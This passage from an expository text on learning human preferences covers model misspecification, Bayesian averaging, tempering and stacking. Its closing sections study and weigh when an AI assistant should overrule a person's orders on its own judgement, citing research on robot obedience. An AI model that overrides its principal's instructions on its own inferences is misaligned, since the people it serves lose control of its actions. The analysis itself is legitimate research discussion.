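The comparisons also limit what we can learn from the labels. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a data set can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses to every prompt reflect secular values, the labels contain no evidence about whether annotators prefer traditional ones.

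On LMArena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Users often voted for toxic responses instead. A reward model that learned this pattern would describe the votes accurately. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, which improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance. The researchers had to decide for themselves to overrule those votes, since the anti-refusal preference fitted the original labels well.

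## When the right model class is uncertain or missing

Every penalty described so far compares model classes that the analyst has already listed. Averaging over these classes works well when the analyst is unsure which one is right, but it can make the analyst very sure of a wrong answer when the right class is not on the list.

### Averaging over the candidates

Naming the model class in a message requires a code for the names, and the lengths of the names correspond to prior probabilities, with shorter names for more probable classes. Two equally likely classes take 1 bit each. If the analyst thinks a constant taste is three times as likely as one that changes during the day, naming the constant-taste class takes 0.42 bits and naming the changing-taste class takes 2 bits. When the list of classes is open-ended, the analyst can number the classes and use a code for whole numbers, which can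 give every class a name of finite length.

Bayesian model averaging doesn't name a class. It predicts with all of them:

P(next choice | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) × P(next choice | x, M)

The weight P(M | x) is proportional to the prior probability of class M times its marginal likelihood. For the coffee drinker, equal priors give model 1 a weight of 0.54 and model 2 a weight of 0.46. Model 1 predicts coffee tomorrow morning with probability 0.68 and model 2 with probability 0.74, so the weighted average is 0.70. For the evening, it is 0.65. An analyst who selected model 1 would use 0.68 for both, treating the taste as constant even though the record hasn't shown that it is. With the three-to-one prior, model 1's weight rises to 0.78.

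Averaging also shortens the message. Encoding the 200 choices takes 184.6 bits with the averaged code, and 185.5 bits if we name model 1 and then use its marginal likelihood. An averaged code is never longer than the best class's code plus the bits needed to name that class.

Averaging utilities across model classes is harder than averaging predictions, because each class has its own unit of utility, set by its noise level. An assistant that adds utilities across classes has to assume these units are the same size.

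### Utilities of unknown shape

An analyst may prefer not to list possible shapes for the utility function at all. Benavoli and Azzimonti use Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole functions. Under a Gaussian process, the utilities at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel determines how closely the utilities at two points are related, and so how smooth the utility function is likely to be. A common kernel makes the correlation between points t and t′

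exp(−(t − t′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is a length scale. A long length scale favours smooth functions and a short one allows rapid changes.

Suppose the coffee drinker's utility gap is a Gaussian process over the time of day with length scale ℓ. The morning and evening gaps are perfectly correlated if ℓ is very long, which gives model 1, and independent if ℓ is very short, which gives model 2. Intermediate values give new candidate models. The table compares their marginal likelihoods, using a normal approximation and a prior standard deviation for each gap equal to the noise level. It also includes a hypothetical case in which the person took coffee on 68 mornings and 68 evenings.

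| Correlation between the gaps | Bits above the shortest code, 74 mornings and 62 evenings | Bits above the shortest code, 68 mornings and 68 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.89 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

With equal shares, the marginal likelihood penalizes the freedom to vary, even though every row has the same two gaps. A prior with a low correlation spreads its probability over many pairs of unequal gaps, leaving less for the equal pair that fits the data. With the actual record, the best correlation lies between those of the two original models. The differences are again small.

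Benavoli and Azzimonti want a model that adjusts its complexity to the data, partly because a perfectly rational person's utility function has to reproduce every recorded preference exactly. But a flexible utility function doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how people make errors. They therefore combine the same Gaussian-process prior with several choice models, including one in which people can't tell close options apart and one in which a person has several conflicting utilities. They also describe methods that learn a function of two options without assigning a utility to either. Only these methods can represent someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee, because no utility function can produce that cycle, however flexible it is.

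### When every candidate is wrong

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified when none of its parameter values matches the process that produced the data. More data reduces the influence of a bad prior but generally not the effect of misspecification. Under standard conditions, the posterior settles on the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the real process, the value that would encode new choices in the fewest bits.

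Jewson reviews an interpretation of Bayes' rule that doesn't need a true model. Among all distributions q over the parameters, the posterior is the one that minimizes

average over q of [−log P(choices | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The variational code for neural networks minimizes this same sum. Under this reading, the posterior is a compromise between fitting the choices and staying near the prior. That compromise still makes sense when the model is wrong, but the posterior's probabilities no longer measure how likely each parameter value is to be true.

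The weights in Bayesian model averaging have the same problem. If one wrong class uses 0.01 bits more than another to encode each choice, the odds after 2,000 choices are about a million to one in favour of the second, however badly both describe the person. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, therefore call model averaging flawed when the right class is not among the candidates.

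The weights can become extreme even when the candidates are equally bad. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example with two coins, which can be adapted to drinks. Suppose a person takes coffee half the time and tea otherwise, but the analyst considers only 0.8 and 0.2 as the probability of coffee, which are equally far from the truth. Each coffee adds 2 bits of evidence for 0.8, and each tea adds 2 bits for 0.2. In more than a third of records of 200 choices, one drink leads by at least 14 cups. A lead of 14 gives 28 bits, or odds of about 270 million to one. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes the same problem in Bayesian analyses of evolutionary trees, which become more certain of an incorrect tree as data accumulate because confidence grows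 faster than accuracy.

### Easy and hard choices under one noise level

Bayesian inference tends towards the least bad of a few candidate models, but it can fail to do so when the number of candidates is unlimited. Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that this failure can occur with rules that assign one of two labels to each case. Their construction also applies to choices if the label is the option a person takes and each rule gives the option that some utility function prefers in each case.

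Suppose 30% of a person's choices are easy and 70% are hard. The person's real utility function predicts every easy choice, but the person departs from it in two of every seven hard choices, so it is wrong 20% of the time. The analyst also considers an endless list of other rules based on irrelevant features. Each predicts every easy choice but does no better than a coin toss on the hard ones, so it is wrong 35% of the time. The analyst assumes that the person slips at the same rate on every choice.

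If an analyst tries enough irrelevant rules, one will match every choice in the record by luck. With 1,000 choices, about 700 are hard, and a given rule matches them all with probability 2^−700. The analyst therefore has to try about 2^700 rules to find a match, and specifying the matching rule takes about 700 bits. Encoding the person's departures from the real utility function takes 722 bits, or 0.722 bits per choice at a slip rate of 20%.

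| Description | Bits per choice to name the rule | Bits per choice for the slips | Total | Errors on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real utility function, one slip rate | about 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 20% |
| Lucky rule, one slip rate | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 35% |
| Real utility function, separate slip rates for easy and hard choices | about 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 20% |

The lucky rule has the shorter message, although it makes nearly twice as many mistakes on new choices. More data doesn't help, because both message lengths grow in proportion to the number of choices and a new lucky rule replaces the old one. The complexity penalty is working correctly here, since the lucky rule's message includes the bits needed to memorize each hard choice. The problem is that the single slip rate wastes bits by allowing for mistakes in easy choices, where the person never makes any. With separate slip rates for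 easy and hard choices, the real utility function would have the shortest message.

Grünwald and Langford prove the failure for two-part MDL, for choosing the rule with the highest posterior probability, and for full Bayesian prediction. It can occur even when the real rule has a prior probability close to 1, which would guarantee success if the noise model were right. The theorem applies only when the list of rules is infinite and their prior probabilities fall slowly. If the kth rule's probability falls roughly as 1/k^d, their construction works only for irrelevant rules whose error rate is below H/(2d), where H is the number of bits per choice needed to encode the real rule's slips. The result doesn't apply to an analyst with a fixed, short list of features, but one who keeps adding features and interactions as data arrive is closer to meeting its assumptions.

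They also give a method that doesn't fail. It chooses the rule with the lowest value of

error rate + √[(ln(1/P(rule)) + ln m) / 2m]

where P(rule) is the prior probability and m is the number of choices. As m grows, the lucky rule's score approaches 0.49, while the real rule's approaches 0.20. Like structural risk minimization, this method minimizes a worst-case bound on the error, and it needs no theory of noise.

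Everyday choices vary in difficulty in much the same way. The logit rule accounts for difficulty caused by a small utility gap, but not by other factors such as tiredness, a confusing layout or an unfamiliar product. In the example above, an irrelevant feature that happens to explain one more mistake saves about 2 bits under a single slip rate, but only 1.3 bits under the correct rates. An analyst who assumes a single slip rate therefore gives such features about 50% too much credit, even when the list of features is finite.

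### Tempering the likelihood

Grünwald and van Ommen show that ordinary regression can go wrong in a similar way. In their simulation, the outcome depends on four variables and the analyst considers models with up to 50. In half the observations, every variable and the outcome are exactly zero. The rest are noisy, but the models assume that all observations are equally noisy. The all-zero observations fit the real relationship perfectly, yet they cause Bayesian inference to favour models with far too many variables. Over the first 100 observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the best model. It eventually recovered, but recovery came much later when the analyst allowed up to 100 variables. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had severe problems.

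The easy observations do harm because a useless variable fits some of the noise in the noisy half, which lowers the estimated noise for the whole data set. That lower estimate also shortens the code for every easy observation. Under maximum likelihood, a useless variable therefore saves about 1.44 bits on average instead of the usual 0.72, enough to offset AIC's entire penalty.

Their repair is to give the data less weight:

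tempered posterior ∝ prior × P(data | θ)^η

The learning rate η is 1 in ordinary Bayesian inference and 0 if the analyst ignores the data. In a two-part message, tempering multiplies the length of the detail by η. If η is 0.4, a feature that takes 7.1 bits to name and state has to save about 18 bits before the analyst includes it. In the example of easy and hard choices, a rate of 0.9 is enough to favor the real utility function, because it reduces that function's total to 0.65 bits per choice and leaves the lucky rule's at 0.70.

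The Safe Bayesian algorithm, or SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it forecasts the observations one at a time, as in prequential coding. It scores each model in the tempered posterior separately and averages their code lengths, whereas prequential coding scores the averaged prediction. The two scores are close unless the posterior mixes very different models. Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing η by the averaged prediction gives values near 1 and doesn't help, because a mixture of bad models can predict well. In their simulations, the mixture encoded the data efficiently even when its squared error was poor. Ordinary Bayesian inference can therefore serve an analyst who only wants short codes, but it may estimate the utilities poorly.

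SafeBayes did much better than ordinary Bayesian inference in these simulations, and only slightly worse in matching simulations where the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the setup to cause trouble, and say that further study is needed to find out whether real data behave this way. Neither they nor Grünwald and Langford tested for the effect in data on people's choices.

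Jewson describes other ways to set the learning rate, such as choosing it so that 95% intervals contain the target value in 95% of repeated samples. A single rate generally can't do this for every parameter. In the earlier example of 50 people who each answer 20 questions, the 1,000 answers are worth about 149 independent ones for estimating the average taste, so the right rate for that average is about 0.15. But a comparison between two conditions that every person experiences is more precise than it would be with 1,000 independent answers, because individual tastes cancel out. At a rate of 0.15, the interval for that comparison would be about three times too wide.

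Tempering also leaves the estimate centred on the same wrong parameter value when data are plentiful. To change that value, the analyst has to replace code length with another measure of misfit. Code length grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so a few surprising choices can have a large effect. If the utility gap is 6 noise levels, one slip takes 8.7 bits to encode, as much as thousands of expected choices combined. Jewson lists several measures that limit the influence of such observations. Their scale is arbitrary, but doubling it makes the posterior more confident without new evidence, so the analyst has to calibrate it separately.

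### Stacking

Stacking combines predictions without treating the weights as probabilities that a class is true. It chooses non-negative weights w_k, which add up to 1, to maximize

Σ_i log Σ_k w_k P(x_i | all the other choices, class k)

This applies leave-one-out cross-validation to the combination instead of to each class. Yao and colleagues recommend this method for combining Bayesian predictions when the true class may be missing.

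Suppose the person who is equally likely to take coffee or tea chooses coffee 107 times and tea 93 times. Model averaging gives nearly all the weight to the candidate with a coffee probability of 0.8. Stacking gives that candidate a weight of 0.56 and the other 0.44, so the combined prediction is 0.535, the observed share of coffee choices. For the original coffee drinker, stacking gives model 2 a weight of about 0.7, compared with 0.46 under model averaging. Stacking gives model 2 more weight for the same reason that cross-validation selects it.

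*A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) reports that stacking can be more robust than Bayesian model averaging, possibly because it sets the weights by cross-validation. But Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats Yao and colleagues' acknowledgment that stacking, as a weighted sum of predictions, can't reproduce a process that combines its parts in some other way. For example, if two independent disturbances affect the same choice, their effects add up inside the utility, and a weighted sum of predictions from two models that each include one disturbance doesn't give the same result.

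Stacking is also less useful for finding out what someone wants. The weights of 0.56 and 0.44 combine a model of someone who strongly prefers coffee with a model of someone who strongly prefers tea. Together the models predict well, but the actual person has no preference, and neither model's utility function would be a sound basis for choosing their drink.

### Signs of a missing class

Code lengths compare candidates only with each other, so they can't show that all of them are bad. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) recommends posterior predictive checks for this purpose. The analyst simulates records from the fitted model and looks for differences from the real record. The check should use a feature that the model wasn't fitted to match. Model 1 always reproduces the share of coffees, but it also predicts how often the person switches drinks from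 one cup to the next. With 136 coffees and 64 teas in random order, there should be about 87 switches, give or take 6. Fewer than one in 100,000 such records would have as few as 60 switches, so if the real record did, the analyst should suspect a habit or some other influence that lasts for several cups.

Another sign is a noise level that rises in particular contexts. The analyst fits the same utilities everywhere but lets the noise level differ between, say, home and work. The comparison needs several utility gaps, since one gap can't distinguish a weaker preference from higher noise. If every gap, relative to the noise level, is half as large at work, the person is probably choosing more erratically there. If three gaps stay the same and one disappears, a feature that matters only at work is a better explanation than extra noise.

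Andreea Bobu and colleagues have applied this idea to each piece of human input for robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections. If none of the reward functions a robot can represent explains a correction well, the robot infers that the input is noisy and learns little from it. This stops the robot from attributing the correction to the wrong feature. But the person may have had a good reason that the robot can't represent, so a high noise estimate should also prompt a search for what its reward functions leave out.

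Economists have a measure that separates inconsistency from misspecification. It applies to people who divide a budget between goods. Some records contain contradictions that no utility function can explain. Hal Varian's index measures these by the smallest reductions in the person's budgets that would remove them. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, propose similar measures of how far the choices conflict with a particular utility function, and use them to select models. In an earlier version, Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2014) split the total for the best function in a family into two parts:

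total incompatibility = inconsistency + misspecification

Suppose the best function in a simple family implies that the person wastes 10% of the budget, because a cheaper purchase would have been equally good. If a 3% adjustment is enough to make the choices consistent with some utility function, the person's inconsistency accounts for 3 percentage points of the waste and the restriction to the simple family accounts for the other 7. Noise alone would make both numbers uncertain, but a large loss from the restriction indicates that a different family could fit much better.

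However, the comparison has no complexity penalty. The 3% comes from the best-fitting of all well-behaved utility functions, much as the model with a separate gap for each occasion gives the best possible fit to the coffee record. With few choices, some utility function will fit almost any record, so the whole total will count as misspecification. An analyst should therefore confirm on new choices that a richer family does better.

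### An assistant that may overrule orders

Misspecification matters most when a system acts on the preferences it has inferred. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot and the person share a reward, a weighted sum of features, but only the person knows the weights. The person chooses orders by the logit rule, so some orders are mistakes. The robot infers the weights from past orders and takes the action that looks best.

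If the robot's model is right, acting on its estimate of the person's preferences is at least as good on average as always obeying. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot uses the posterior average of the person's preference weights, and that it obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, though it also learns more slowly.

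A wrong noise level does no harm if the robot uses maximum likelihood. Doubling the assumed noise doubles all the estimated weights, so the same action still comes out best. A robot that averages over a posterior lacks this protection, because the assumed noise determines how much it relies on the orders relative to the prior. It is therefore more fragile than the maximum-likelihood robot when the model is wrong, even though it is optimal when the model is right.

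Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to include too many features than too few. With only one feature, a robot that chooses among ten actions can explain an order only for the action with the highest value of that feature or the one with the lowest. It will treat an order for any of the other eight as a mistake. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of the features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

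This advice seems to conflict with a complexity penalty, which removes features, and with Grünwald and Langford's theorem, in which irrelevant features cause the failure. The simulated robots had a finite list of features and the right theory of noise, so they would learn to ignore the irrelevant features after enough orders. With uneven noise and an ever-growing list, that isn't guaranteed. An assistant can still use the short model to predict and a longer one to check, before overruling an order, whether an omitted feature would explain it.

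Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and fits a separate set of weights to each. If its features are adequate, nearly every order should be the best action under the weights fitted to it. If too many orders fail this test, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when they weren't.

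However, the test cannot detect when a robot lacks just one of the ten real features. With nine features, the robot can find weights that make any one of ten randomly generated actions the best, so it passes every time. Passing shows only that the robot can explain each order separately, not that the same weights explain all of them.

### Asking, deferring and acting cautiously

A modest doubt about the model class can reverse a decision. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that a person would be better off with something other than what they ordered. Overruling the order gains 1 unit if the assistant is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. The expected gain is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, so the assistant should overrule. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant's model lacks something important, in which case its judgement is no better than a coin toss. The chance of being right falls to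 90.5%, and the expected gain becomes 0.905 − 0.95 = −0.045, so the assistant should not overrule.

Asking the person is better than either option if they can answer reliably. If the interruption reduces utility by 0.2 units, the expected gain from asking is about 0.7. A question chosen to narrow down the assistant's weights can only distinguish between utility functions the assistant already considers, while an open question like "Why do you want tea today?" can reveal a feature that no one had listed. People tire of questions, so asking suits rare, high-stakes decisions better than routine ones like making coffee.

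Deferring to the person's orders requires no model of the person, so it is the natural choice when a predictive check fails. But it leaves the person's mistakes uncorrected, and it isn't possible for the many decisions on which they have given no order.

For those decisions, the assistant can act cautiously by choosing something acceptable under a range of models. Jewson describes the corresponding sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the model slightly and checks whether the conclusion changes. Analysts often try only the alternatives that come to mind, and caution based on such a list doesn't protect against an allergy that isn't on it. Actions the person can reverse are safer because they limit the damage whatever the model has left out.

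All three remedies depend on how likely it is that the model class is wrong. The assistant's record of past decisions is a better guide to that probability than code lengths, which can't be computed for a class that nobody has written down. If the person reversed 3 of the last 30 decisions in which the assistant overruled an order, the assistant can estimate its error rate at 10%, or higher if the person missed some mistakes.
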